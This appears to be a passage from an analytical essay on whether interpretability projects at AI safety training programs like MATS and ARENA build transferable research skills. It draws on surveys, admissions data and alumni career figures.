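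Some people think probing is the wrong test of autoencoders. In the comments on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the MATS project, one person argued that even a perfect autoencoder might perform worse than standard probes. A probe needs someone to choose a concept in advance, whereas an autoencoder is most useful for finding concepts nobody thought of. The objection seems right, and a reply accepted that the results matter little to someone who only wants discovery. Kantamneni and Engels said that existing autoencoder tools made it considerably easier to spot problems in datasets, although logistic regression eventually revealed the same ones. But people who value autoencoders for discovery still need to show that these tools lead to something a simpler method could not have found.

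### More than one explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network meets the field's own standards. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation by computer. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can do this. For example, one checks for "at least one, but not both", and another checks for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

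Researchers who want to show which algorithm a network uses tend to take one of two approaches. Some find a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, then interpret that part. Others start from an algorithm, look for neurons whose values match its steps, and check that changing a step alters the output in the same way as changing the matching neurons. Méloux and colleagues found that both approaches gave perfect scores to explanations that contradict each other. In a network that computes XOR, several different parts reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single part could have several valid interpretations. The two algorithms they tested with the second approach both fitted perfectly, each in more than one place.

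Nobody can check every explanation of a language model, so it is hard to know how serious the problem of multiple explanations fitting the same model is. A larger network has more places where an algorithm could seem to fit, but also more behavior that an explanation must match. Méloux and colleagues also discussed the view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Without settling that question, a trainee can write down a second algorithm before testing the first and look for an intervention where the two predict different outcomes. If there isn't one, the trainee should claim only what the two algorithms have in common.

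### Weak habits or useful scepticism

One could conclude from these studies that interpretability is a poor place to learn hypothesis testing. Its methods often produce readable, satisfying explanations, and Korznikov and colleagues got them even from partly random autoencoders, one of which had a latent for words expressing kindness. The corrections also came late. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues helped introduce the method in September 2023 with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, for which Cunningham thanked MATS for its support. Heap and colleagues first released their results in January 2025. When Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed the literature soon afterwards, they knew of only two earlier papers showing that autoencoders did not help with a practical task.

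MATS's interpretability-heavy Winter 2023–24 cohort fell between those dates. A fellow who worked on autoencoders that winter could have got high scores and finished the program a year before anyone showed that a random network could score about as well. That feedback would have come too late for the fellow to learn from the mistake during the project.

Defenders of the field can answer that fellows found some of these problems themselves. Makelov and Lange were MATS fellows when they described the patching illusion, and Kantamneni and Engels did their project in Nanda's MATS stream. Kantamneni and Engels had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the baselines, but they wrote in their post that they were "initially tricked by promising results" several times, and that the improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Their paper was accepted at the International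 Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main conferences in machine learning, so fellows can get career credit for a negative result.

Interpretability also makes some of these checks unusually easy. Anyone can download the untrained versions of the Pythia models, and Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single GPU to train each autoencoder. The habit of running such checks may also carry over to other research. Someone who has seen a random network get a good score might well ask what score an agent would get by always choosing the longest answer when they build an evaluation.

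This reply shows that some fellows learned to be sceptical, but not that fellows generally do. Engels had already published interpretability research in 2024, so he may have been more careful than most newcomers. Heap, Méloux and Korznikov worked at universities and research institutes, and their corrections did not depend on fellowships. Published corrections also leave out the fellows who never noticed a flaw, so they will make trainees look more sceptical than they are. The evidence that the field has become more sceptical is better than the evidence that its newcomers have.

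Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Someone could take the final write-ups from MATS cohorts before and after early 2025, hide the names and dates, and record whether each one included a random baseline, a simple competing method, a held-out test and a rival explanation where these applied. If the checks became common only in work on autoencoders, fellows probably learned a rule about one tool. If they also became common in work with newer methods, that would suggest a general habit. Including write-ups by evaluations fellows would show whether interpretability fellows test their hypotheses any less well, which none of these studies address.

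Testing trainees directly would be better. At the start and end of a program, a mentor could give fellows descriptions of latents from a randomly initialized Pythia model, without saying where they came from, and ask what they would conclude and which experiment they would run next. If interpretability projects teach scepticism, more fellows should ask for a baseline at the end than at the start. If the projects teach trust in attractive explanations, fellows should become more confident and ask for baselines no more often. The mentor could then give the same fellows a suspiciously good evaluation result to see whether any scepticism they learned extends beyond interpretability.

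Some teaching has already changed. By September 2025, Nanda was advising newcomers to assume their results are false until they have tried hard to disprove them, and to test each rival explanation with an experiment. He wants them to practise this from their first projects, which last a few days each. He also called the wave of papers making small improvements to autoencoders, including some of his own, a fad that was ending, though he still counts using an autoencoder among the essential techniques to learn. His advice on testing results is sound, but a trainee who agrees with it can still overlook a missing baseline in their own project.

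Bootcamp exercises are a natural place to practise testing hypotheses. Participants who replicate a published result learn the technique, but they know in advance that it is supposed to work. An instructor could then have them run the same code on a randomised network and explain any score that stays high. In the patching exercise, participants could search for the best direction in a layer that plays no part in the task, then work out why the patch succeeds.

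## How trainees, mentors and selectors rate skills

ARENA's and MATS's evidence about skills consists mostly of ratings. ARENA's participants rate themselves, and MATS's mentors rate their fellows. Mentors' choices among applicants also give some idea of which skills different research groups want. Neither program appears to have run tests in which an instructor hands trainees a suspicious result and sees what they ask for.

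### Before and after the bootcamp

ARENA surveys participants before the first day and again on the last. It asks them to rate their competence in each subject from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). In May and June 2026, the average rating of the 26 participants in ARENA's eighth round rose from 3.7 to 6.4 in interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. Earlier rounds produced similar numbers:

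| Round | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | 3.4 to 6.1 (+2.7) | 3.2 to 6.4 (+3.2) | 3.9 to 7.5 (+3.6) |
| ARENA 6.0 | 3.7 to 6.1 (+2.4) | 3.2 to 5.8 (+2.6) | 4.2 to 7.0 (+2.8) |
| ARENA 7.0 | 3.7 to 7.0 (+3.3) | 4.0 to 7.0 (+3.0) | 4.5 to 7.9 (+3.4) |
| ARENA 8.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 (+2.7) | 3.0 to 6.0 (+3.0) | 3.7 to 7.3 (+3.6) |

The figures are slightly inconsistent. The report on ARENA 8.0 gives the final interpretability rating as 6.4 in one place and 6.3 in another. The report on ARENA 6.0 has two sets of starting ratings, one of which matches the previous round's exactly and is probably left over from it.

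Evaluations had the largest gain in all four rounds. In ARENA 7.0 its lead over interpretability was only 0.1 points, too small to be meaningful with 29 participants. But if the three subjects were equal and the rounds independent, the chance of evaluations leading all four times would be about 1 in 81. A week of direct teaching in evaluations therefore raised participants' ratings at least as much as a week of interpretability did.

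Several things other than learning could explain the gap. The evaluations week was the last taught week, so it was freshest in people's minds when they filled in the second survey. Participants may also picture different experts when they think of a 10, and someone who has just struggled through sparse autoencoders knows how much more there is to learn about interpretability. When ARENA asked about specific tasks instead, the gains were closer together. In the 2026 summer round, confidence in identifying a circuit (the parts of a network that together perform a task) rose by 3.6 points, compared with 3.1 for designing an evaluation and 3.8 for building an AI agent.

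Some participants in ARENA 6.0 pointed out that self-ratings can also understate improvement if people overrate themselves at the start. Someone might rate their skill in evaluations at 4 before the course, realise by the second day that 2 would have been fairer, and finish with a rating of 6. The survey would then record a gain of two points instead of four. In the next two rounds, ARENA asked participants how accurate their first ratings had been. In ARENA 7.0, roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves and got it about right. In ARENA 8.0, most thought they had got it about right, a sizeable minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and two thought they had overestimated. So the errors don't seem to run consistently in one direction, although this check is itself a self-rating.

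Ratings also depend on the rater. ARENA 8.0 had the most applicants of any round and the most academically senior participants, yet those participants rated their starting skills in reinforcement learning and evaluations lower than the previous cohort had. ARENA attributes this to researchers with doctorates in other fields being especially aware of what they don't know. If that is right, a 3.7 from one cohort and a 4.5 from another could reflect the same level of skill.

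### Why the bootcamp ratings cannot show transfer

Even perfectly accurate ratings would not show whether skills learned in one subject transfer to another. ARENA taught each of these subjects directly for a week and did not test anyone in a subject it had left out. The interpretability week may have made the evaluations week easier, but ARENA measured these skills only at the start and end of the program, so the rise from 3.7 to 7.3 combines any such help with the effect of direct teaching.

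ARENA could separate the two fairly easily by randomly assigning half the participants to start with interpretability and half with reinforcement learning. Before the evaluations week, everyone would design the same small evaluation, and a grader who didn't know the assignments would score the results. If the interpretability half did better, interpretability would have given them something that a week of other machine learning had not. With 13 people in each half, the difference would need to be about 0.8 standard deviations to reach twice its standard error, so ARENA would probably have to repeat the comparison over several rounds.

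O'Rourke and McDougall, who wrote the report on ARENA's second round in 2023, wanted to measure how well people had learned without relying on self-ratings. They suggested judging final projects on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and research engineering quality. Three years later, ARENA's impact reports still rely mainly on surveys.

One comment from ARENA 8.0 is weak evidence that skills don't transfer automatically from interpretability to evaluations. Some participants wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong or weak, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. Both areas require these skills, and the participants had finished a week of interpretability two weeks earlier. A week is much less practice than a fellowship project, and ARENA doesn't report how many people asked. Still, someone who has learned to patch an irrelevant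 attention head may not know the equivalent check for an agent that fixes software.

Participants also estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone. In ARENA 8.0 they estimated 1.3 weeks for evaluations, 2.4 for interpretability and 3.3 for reinforcement learning. This partly supports the case for starting with interpretability, because people who do so can apparently learn the basics of evaluations soon afterwards. But if most able people can learn those basics in about a week, arriving partly prepared for them doesn't help interpretability fellows much. The harder parts of evaluations, such as running thousands of agents reliably or deciding which threats matter, would better test whether earlier training had helped, but a one-week course can't cover them in depth.

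### What MATS fellows and their mentors reported

MATS asked fellows in its Winter 2023–24 cohort to rate themselves out of 10 on four abilities at the start and end of the ten-week program. Some of these abilities are closer to general research skill than others.

- **Depth** meant technical skill in the fellow's own research direction. The example for interpretability was how well the fellow could use TransformerLens and other tools. The average rating rose by 1.53 points.
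- **Breadth** meant understanding the research plans of the main AI safety organisations. A fellow who deserved a 10 could discuss any organisation's plans so fluently that its own researchers would take them for a colleague. This rose by 1.93 points, the most of the four.
- **Research taste** meant being able to steer a project independently. A fellow at 3 is seldom confident about when to drop a direction, a fellow at 5 can notice being stuck without necessarily finding something better, and a fellow at 8 can usually find and pursue good directions alone. This rose by 1.35 points.
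- **Theory of change** meant having a well-developed view of how AI could cause harm and how one's own research would help. This rose by 1.25 points.

The depth question measures the skill least likely to transfer, since a fellow could gain two points by mastering one software library. Breadth is useful in any area of AI safety, but fellows can pick it up from seminars and discussions, whatever their project is about. Taste is the best candidate for a general skill, and the average gain was about two-thirds of the distance from 3 to 5. However, MATS published averages only for the whole cohort, about half of which presented interpretability research, so the interpretability fellows' gains in taste could have been larger or smaller.

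Some fellows rated themselves lower at the end than at the start. MATS thought the fellows' standards might have shifted from day to day, or that they might have realised how much they didn't know.

Mentors rated the fellows on the same four abilities halfway through, in the fifth week. The averages were 7.4 for depth, 6.9 for breadth, 7.2 for taste and 7.0 for theory of change, and mentors tended to rate fellows higher than fellows rated themselves. These ratings are reassuring because they come from experienced researchers, but each mentor gave only one set, so they can't show whether the fellows had improved since they arrived.

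The mentors also judged what each fellow could probably achieve within a year if they wanted to. Of the 56 fellows they assessed, they thought 43 (77%) could write a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 (41%) could get a job offer from an AI laboratory's safety team, and nine could found a new AI safety research organisation. These judgements concern the level a fellow had reached by the middle of the program, not how much of it came from the program, and mentors who work closely with a fellow may be generous. The judgements are also little evidence that fellows can move between research areas, because an interpretability fellow can publish an interpretability paper at a top conference and get a job on a laboratory's interpretability team without doing any other kind of research.

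People other than the fellows and their mentors also graded some of the work at MATS. Ten alumni graded the written research plans, with a median score of 76 out of 100, and people at the closing symposium graded the talks, with an average of 86. The plans and talks were each graded only once, so the scores can't show whether fellows improved. In the research plan, every fellow also had to describe the threat that motivated their project and explain how the project would reduce it. This made them practise threat modelling, a skill that an interpretability project can easily leave out. If interpretability fellows later turned out to be good at choosing what to evaluate, this requirement would be part of the reason.

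Fellows also listed obstacles to a career in AI safety research. Fewer named a lack of software engineering experience at the end of the program than at the start, whereas in the previous summer's cohort the number rose. MATS thought both changes were small enough to be chance. So there is little sign that fellows in either cohort thought ten weeks of research had given them the engineering experience they lacked.

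### The skills that employers name

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they needed. For technical jobs, they named:

- further machine learning training, of the sort that bootcamps provide;
- knowing when quick, rough code will do and when code has to last;
- finding one's way around a large codebase and understanding unfamiliar infrastructure quickly;
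- coordinating and communicating across teams;
- research taste, which MATS described as perhaps the most essential and the hardest to develop.

Interpretability projects give practice in the first of these and in the rough half of the second. They may also develop taste, if the fellow has a good mentor and enough time. They do little for the third. The interviewees seem to have thought fellowships in general have this gap, because some suggested giving fellows access to large shared codebases where they could contribute changes and deal with other people's work.

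Many organisations wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research plan. This supports the argument for interpretability projects as general training, since they give trainees more practice in fast experimentation than in any other skill. But the interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of it. They said that experienced engineers could tell when an AI had written badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted it. Most of the technical organisations expected that within two years they would put more value on people who can open up new lines of research.

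MATS also reported that AI companies mostly choose their own engineers for jobs that put safety methods into their products. Outsiders with specific expertise can still be considered for safety research jobs. MATS's example was expertise in evaluating language models, not interpretability, which is weak evidence against interpretability as preparation for these jobs because it is only one example.

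These are one interviewer's impressions of 23 conversations, and MATS did not publish how many people named each skill. The interviewees described what they wanted in a new colleague, which doesn't show where someone could best learn those skills. MATS does not report asking them the question most relevant to this argument, whether they would rather hire an interpretability fellow or an equally able evaluations fellow for a job in evaluations. Some interviewees said that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. MATS's mentors may find this difficult too, and their high ratings partly reflect how well a fellow works with a mentor close at hand.

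### Which applicants each research area chose

People would probably find it easier to move between evaluations and interpretability teams if both looked for the same qualities in applicants. *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis*, dated 10 May 2026, has relevant figures, but they need careful handling. It is an unsigned collection of 31 short analyses of MATS admissions data on a general-purpose web host. It evidently draws on detailed admissions records, but it is unclear whether MATS endorses it. Some of its notes read as if an AI coding agent wrote them, such as one saying that a data problem had been "Saved to project memory".

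About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, according to these pages. A language model scored applications for MATS's Empirical track on research skill, machine learning engineering, software engineering, mathematics and soft skills. Applicants who passed this screen then applied to individual streams, which ranked the people they wanted.

In *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, the unnamed writer grouped the streams by research area and fitted a logistic regression for each group. This is a formula that estimates the chance that at least one stream in the group ranked an applicant, based on the applicant's five scores. The coefficients were:

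| | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Applicants | 604 | 699 | 627 |
| Applicants ranked | 41 | 60 | 59 |
| Research skill | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | -0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | -0.43 | +0.46 |

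Each coefficient describes how the odds of being ranked change when one score is a standard deviation higher and the other four stay the same. A standard deviation is the typical distance between an applicant's score and the average. To turn a coefficient into a multiplier on the odds, one raises e (about 2.718) to that power. For mathematics in interpretability,

e^1.16 ≈ 3.2,

so the odds are about three times as high. Take an applicant with a 7% chance of being ranked by an interpretability stream, which is odds of 0.07/0.93 ≈ 0.075. If the applicant were one standard deviation better at mathematics, the odds would be 0.075 × 3.2 ≈ 0.24, and the chance about 19%. For an applicant with the same 7% chance in evaluations, the same improvement would change it to about 6%. The software engineering coefficient in control and oversight, +0.49, multiplies the odds by about 1.6.

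On these figures, interpretability streams strongly favoured mathematics and research skill, while control and oversight streams leaned towards software engineering and soft skills. Evaluation streams had only weak preferences among these scores, apart from an odd one against soft skills. The formula also predicted their choices less well. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen ranked applicant above a randomly chosen unranked one, was 0.84 for interpretability, 0.75 for control and oversight, and 0.67 for evaluations. Guessing would give 0.5. Evaluation streams may have wanted something the five scores don't capture, such as knowledge of biology or computer security, since the group included streams on both.

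The evaluation streams' weak preferences could be mildly encouraging for someone moving from interpretability. Before fitting the formula, the writer had adjusted the research skill score for relevance. Experience directly related to the streams a person applied to counted in full, experience in a neighbouring area at 85%, and distant experience at 60%. These multipliers came from the admissions process and are a guess about how well skills transfer. Interpretability streams put a lot of weight on the adjusted score and evaluation streams put almost none on it, so a newcomer from another area may be at less of a disadvantage in evaluations. The coefficient of +0.81 may also partly reflect interpretability streams preferring people who had already done interpretability.

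The coefficients are based on few people. Interpretability streams ranked only 41 people in total, and the formula used just over half of the applicants because the others had incomplete scores. The five coefficients are therefore based on perhaps 20 or 25 ranked people, and the table has no margins of error. The writer also warned that negative coefficients often come from overlap between the scores. If people with high soft-skills scores also tend to score well on something else, it can be hard to separate the two effects, and the penalty for soft skills in evaluations may be an artefact of this overlap.

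The text and the tables also disagree in places. According to the text on that page, control and oversight streams weighted mathematics strongly negatively, but the table gives the weight as +0.15. The text on how well application data predict later ratings gives a figure under 25%, but two of the three results below it are higher. The page on alumni has a similar mismatch. The table entries are probably more reliable, since a program presumably calculated them, but they need to be checked against the original data.

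Individual streams also varied a great deal. MATS's central process combined the five scores into one overall score, and *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares that score with the order in which 25 streams ranked their chosen applicants. The correlations ranged from -0.60 to +0.88. But all except one of these streams ranked between 5 and 13 people, and two unrelated rankings of eight people will have a correlation of 0.6 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in eight. Little of this variation is therefore reliable evidence of what any one mentor wants.

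The comparison of research areas also leaves out Nanda's stream, because he selects his fellows separately, so the interpretability column lacks one of the field's main trainers. *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* does include 23 of his trainees who had also entered the regular admissions process. Fourteen of them failed the central screen, but eight of those fourteen were still ranked. Overall, 13 of the 23 (57%) were ranked, compared with 19% of the applicants who reached the last stage of the Empirical track.

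If evaluation or control streams had ranked these trainees, that would be quite good evidence that other areas want people with interpretability training. But the writer didn't know whether other streams had ranked them or whether the rankings came from Nanda's own process. Someone with access to the records could quickly check. Even if other streams did rank them, Nanda had picked these trainees from a large number of applicants, and other mentors may have liked the same people for the same reasons.

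### What selection can and cannot reveal about learning

A mentor's choice of applicants reflects what the mentor hopes they already know. If interpretability mentors choose people who are good at mathematics, that doesn't mean that interpretability projects teach mathematics, or that people who are weaker at it would learn less from those projects. Similarly, if control mentors prefer software engineers, an interpretability fellow might still do well in a control stream. The fellow might learn the engineering within a month, or the mentors might be wrong about what the work requires.

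Selectors do seem to make such mistakes. In the admissions analysis, scores on a general coding test predicted admission in three cohorts but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. Part of the reason may be that the programs mostly admitted people with high scores, so the scores varied too little among those admitted to explain much about who did best. The finding undermines the idea that admissions preferences reliably identify the skills people need, though it does not prove that coding ability is useless in a fellowship.

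*C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses everything available at the application stage to predict mentors' ratings. This explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. The rest can't all be credited to what fellows learned during the program, because it also reflects luck in getting a good project, how well mentor and fellow got on, differences in mentors' strictness, and any abilities the application failed to measure.

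Mentors' ratings also may not distinguish between skills. In the four cohorts before summer 2026, mentors rated fellows on technical skill in their area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that one underlying factor accounted for between 60% and 69% of the variation in these ratings, compared with the roughly 25% expected if the four qualities were unrelated. It attributes this to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every individual rating. The qualities may also really go together, because able and motivated people tend to be good at most things.

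Some employers told MATS that they would like fellows to leave with a structured assessment from their mentor, covering taste, speed, communication and independence. If a mentor's four scores mostly reflect one overall opinion, an evaluations team could learn from them whether the mentor thought highly of the fellow, but not much about which skills the fellow would bring. The same problem would make the ratings less useful for studying how skills transfer.

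If interpretability streams admit stronger mathematicians and more accomplished researchers than other streams, differences between their alumni could partly reflect who was admitted. A fair comparison would have to match people on their application scores. Ideally, it would use applicants whom both kinds of stream had wanted, because their choice of stream would depend more on chance or taste and less on ability.

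The admissions test could also measure learning better than any of these ratings. Applicants took a two-part test of research taste, the quality that employers told MATS was hardest to find. MATS could give fellows a new version at the end of the program, marked by people who don't know which version came first or what the fellow worked on. If interpretability and evaluations fellows improved equally on questions about research in areas neither group had studied, the choice of subject would matter little for teaching taste.

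## Where alumni work: surveys and public profiles

Mentors rate fellows during a program, but an interpretability project is general training only if it helps people afterwards. Since 2024, MATS and others have tried to trace where alumni of AI safety fellowships end up. Most of the alumni they have traced are still in AI safety. Much less is known about the rest, and almost nothing about whether any alumni changed research topics.

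### The 2024 survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from Winter 2021–22 to Summer 2023. Replies came from 72 people, or 46% of these alumni. A fifth of respondents had a doctorate, and the rest were split evenly between those whose highest degree was a bachelor's and those whose highest was a master's.

MATS reports that 78% of respondents were doing alignment research. This combines the 49% who were working or interning on alignment or AI control with the 29% who were doing alignment research independently. The independent group is harder to interpret, because people also do independent research while they look for something else, as several alumni were doing in a later MATS follow-up.

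Only one respondent (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, meaning making systems more powerful. MATS first published this figure as 7%, then corrected it after finding that it had counted people outside the survey's scope. Two more alumni who worked on capabilities replied in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Including them would have made it 3 out of 74 (4%), but MATS thought that would be misleading because it had left out other late replies too. A few people can change the percentage a lot in a survey this small. MATS's career records over a longer period apparently show about eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities, compared with 35 to one in the survey.

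### Alumni who did not reply

People who have left AI safety have less reason to fill in a questionnaire about their career in it, so the 78% is probably too high for alumni as a whole. It is possible to work out how much too high it could be. If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 of them did not reply. The respondents known to be in the field number 0.78 × 72 ≈ 56. If none of the others were in the field, the true share would be

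56 / 157 ≈ 36%,

and if all of them were, it would be

(56 + 85) / 157 ≈ 90%.

Neither extreme is likely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be doing alignment research, the overall share would be about 57%. For it to be 80%, about 70 of the 85 non-respondents would have to be doing alignment research, a slightly higher rate than among respondents. Counting only jobs and internships, and leaving out independent research, gives a range of 22% to 76%.

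Publications are public, so they offer a rough check on how representative survey respondents are. In MATS's next survey, in 2025, 49 of the 63 respondents from the cohorts between Winter 2023–24 and Winter 2024–25 (78%) had published since the program. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a publication tracker covering 199 fellows from the same cohorts, of whom 146 (73%) had at least one publication. The tracker probably covers a longer period, and the two counts may define a publication differently. Still, the gap is small, which suggests that respondents were not wildly unrepresentative, at least in whether they had published. This is weaker evidence about jobs, because someone can publish a paper from their fellowship and then leave the field.

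### After the extension

MATS also followed up on a smaller group, the 36 fellows whose four-month extension ended in July 2024. About five months later, 18 of them answered a survey or gave an interview. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no job or other paid position. A third of respondents were doing independent research and 22% were doing a PhD.

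Most fellows in this group had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to do this and succeeded. One person did get a technical job at such a company, but not in safety. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of safety jobs, so the survey results reflect the job market as well as the alumni.

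These fellows came from the Winter 2023–24 program, in which about half of the closing talks featured interpretability, so they are probably the most interpretability-heavy group for which career results exist. But MATS reported results for the group as a whole, and 18 respondents were too few for a comparison between topics to mean much.

### Public profiles

Researchers can look up alumni's public profiles instead of relying on questionnaires. One analyst reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles of current participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety. The analyst called the estimate directional and acknowledged that it was made quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement, without a formal definition, to decide who counted.

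Public profiles also miss some alumni, because people choose what to list. The analyst thought the dataset covered between a third and a half of all alumni. Someone who did a fellowship and then became a banker may well leave it off, and at least one reader of the analysis suspected that many of the missing people had left the field. A few others may be missing because they are senior enough in AI safety that they no longer mention a fellowship.

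The same arithmetic as before gives the following limits:

| | Alumni | Traced | In AI safety | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS's first four programs | 157 | 72 | 56 | 36% | 90% |
| MATS extension of spring 2024 | 36 | 18 | 15 | 42% | 92% |
| Nine fellowships, if profiles cover half of alumni | 1,294 | 647 | 518 | 40% | 90% |
| Nine fellowships, if profiles cover a third of alumni | 1,941 | 647 | 518 | 27% | 93% |

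The extension row counts people who did some safety-related work as well as people who did it full-time.

Several of the nine programs also have little to do with machine learning. GovAI's fellowship, with 118 profiles, is about the governance of AI, and Tarbell's is for journalists. If the overall figure of 80% is about right, people without training in empirical machine learning are staying in the field too. Alumni of an interpretability project could therefore stay at the same rate even if the project had no effect on whether they stayed.

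The profiles also show that about one fellow in five did more than one of these late-stage fellowships or similar programs. Among those from MATS, 15% had done another fellowship beforehand and 7% did one afterwards. An alum who now builds evaluations may therefore have learned that in a different program.

### MATS's own figures

After the 2024 survey, Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, wrote that the survey's employment data were incomplete and that MATS was researching where each alum worked, information that is usually public (Kidd, in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*). In an advert for the cohort after summer 2025, MATS said that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In one advert for summer 2026, MATS kept the same cut-off date, but in another it said that "about 80% of alumni" worked directly in the field and did not mention the cut-off.

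The cut-off date matters because MATS has grown quickly and a large share of its alumni are recent. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports that, as of September 2026, 631 researchers had taken part and 75% of alumni were working in AI alignment, transparency and security. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that people are leaving, because recent graduates may still be looking for jobs.

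If MATS did trace nearly everyone, these figures are better evidence than the survey. But neither its home page nor the advert without a cut-off date gives the number of people traced or defines safety work. A programmer at an AI company whose team builds both products and safeguards could be counted either way. Kidd has written that an independent analysis by a capable team would obviously be preferable to an internal one (Kidd). It would be fairly cheap to have outsiders classify a random sample of alumni and check how often they agreed with MATS.

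### What alumni think helped them

In the 2024 survey, 54% of respondents (about 39 people) had applied for a job since the program and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. When MATS asked how the program had helped in these hiring rounds, 49% said it had increased their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them legible career capital (achievements an employer can easily recognise, such as a paper or a well-known mentor), and 8% said it had made no difference.

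Skill came out ahead, but only by about 19 people to 15. Many people will have trouble telling the two apart. One alum credited a job to "the skills I built and workshop paper I produced at MATS", and both came out of the same project. Applicants also usually learn whether they got an offer, but seldom why.

The results of the 2025 survey appear in the unsigned collection of MATS analyses that also contains the admissions figures. This survey had 123 respondents, mostly from recent cohorts. By then more than 450 people had been through the program, so roughly a quarter of them replied. Their explanations of how MATS had helped were:

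| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Strengthened résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

According to the accompanying text, connections and the résumé dominate the list, and direct skill development was named less often. This misdescribes the table, where skill comes first, although its lead of two people over the résumé is negligible. The writer may have been thinking of the answers in groups. Connections, résumé and reference together received 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill, but some people probably chose more than one of them.

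On either reading, alumni thought that much of what MATS did for them was to help other people notice and trust them. That can be very valuable early in a career, but it is different from skill transfer. A strong reference could get an interpretability fellow a job in evaluations even if the project had taught the fellow nothing useful for that job.

The survey option also combines research skill with technical skill. Someone who learned to doubt their own results and someone who mastered TransformerLens would both have ticked it, though only the first skill is likely to help in evaluations.

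The same survey's employer table is hard to believe. Its percentages imply that, of 106 respondents, 101 were at AI safety organisations and 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 would have to be in both groups. Some would be, if safety teams at AI companies count as safety organisations, but the table also puts all four respondents from the spring 2024 extension at frontier labs, where MATS had found almost nobody from that group in December 2024. The columns probably measure something broader than a current job, or contain an error. According to the index to the unsigned MATS analysis, the people who chose to answer were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and the survey should be treated as an upper bound.

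### Skills they might have gained elsewhere

MATS also asked alumni in 2024 whether the program had made any of their outcomes worse. Many said no, but three of the published answers were about technical skills.

One respondent would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in a machine learning job, which involved harder technical problems and deeper work on the underlying systems than the faster, higher-level work at MATS. Another would probably have spent more time learning to code, but would later have spent time on the theoretical research they did at MATS, so their total programming time would have been about the same. The third would rather have attended a year later, because they have since gained more machine learning skills through ARENA.

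Three comments can't show how common this was. MATS chose which answers to publish, and at least one of the three people had worked on theory, not interpretability. But retention figures leave out what fellows would have learned otherwise, and the first comment is a good example. A machine learning engineer who joins MATS gives up several months of paid practice in the skills that employers told MATS they wanted, such as working with unfamiliar infrastructure. The research experience might still make the fellowship worthwhile, but the engineer might end up less prepared for a job that involves running thousands of agents reliably.

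Fellows on the spring 2024 extension had similar worries. Of the 16 who answered a survey near its end, at least 60% were concerned about their technical readiness, for example because leading labs asked for three to five years of engineering experience. MATS concluded that the program didn't seem to fully address this. Fellows also wanted better resources on managing experimental results, sharing a programming environment within a team, and using reinforcement learning to train language models. Interpretability fellows praised the tools and tutorials in their area, including Nanda's training phase. Good tutorials make interpretability projects easier to start, but may also be part of why these projects teach less about setting up experiments from scratch.

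Alumni most valued parts of MATS that were not specific to any topic. In the 2024 survey, 82% said that their peers were the most valuable part of the program or added a significant share of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Alumni who got less from their mentors mostly had mentors with little time or little mentoring experience. Kidd describes a common experience of MATS as gaining a deep understanding of one subfield and a shallow understanding of a dozen others that peers are working on (Kidd). An interpretability fellow who shares an office with people building evaluations might become interested in evaluations, learn the basics from them and hear about a job. The fellow could have got these benefits while working on almost any project.

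### Who would have done well anyway

The analysis of MATS publications used a formula based only on application data to predict, with some success, which fellows would go on to publish. The formula's AUC was between 0.72 and 0.78 in four cohorts, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These figures are probably too high, because the writer tested the formula on the same fellows used to fit it. The lower ends of the margins of error were also only a little above 0.5. In the two most recent cohorts, the most useful predictor was reviewers' score for the applicant's publication record.

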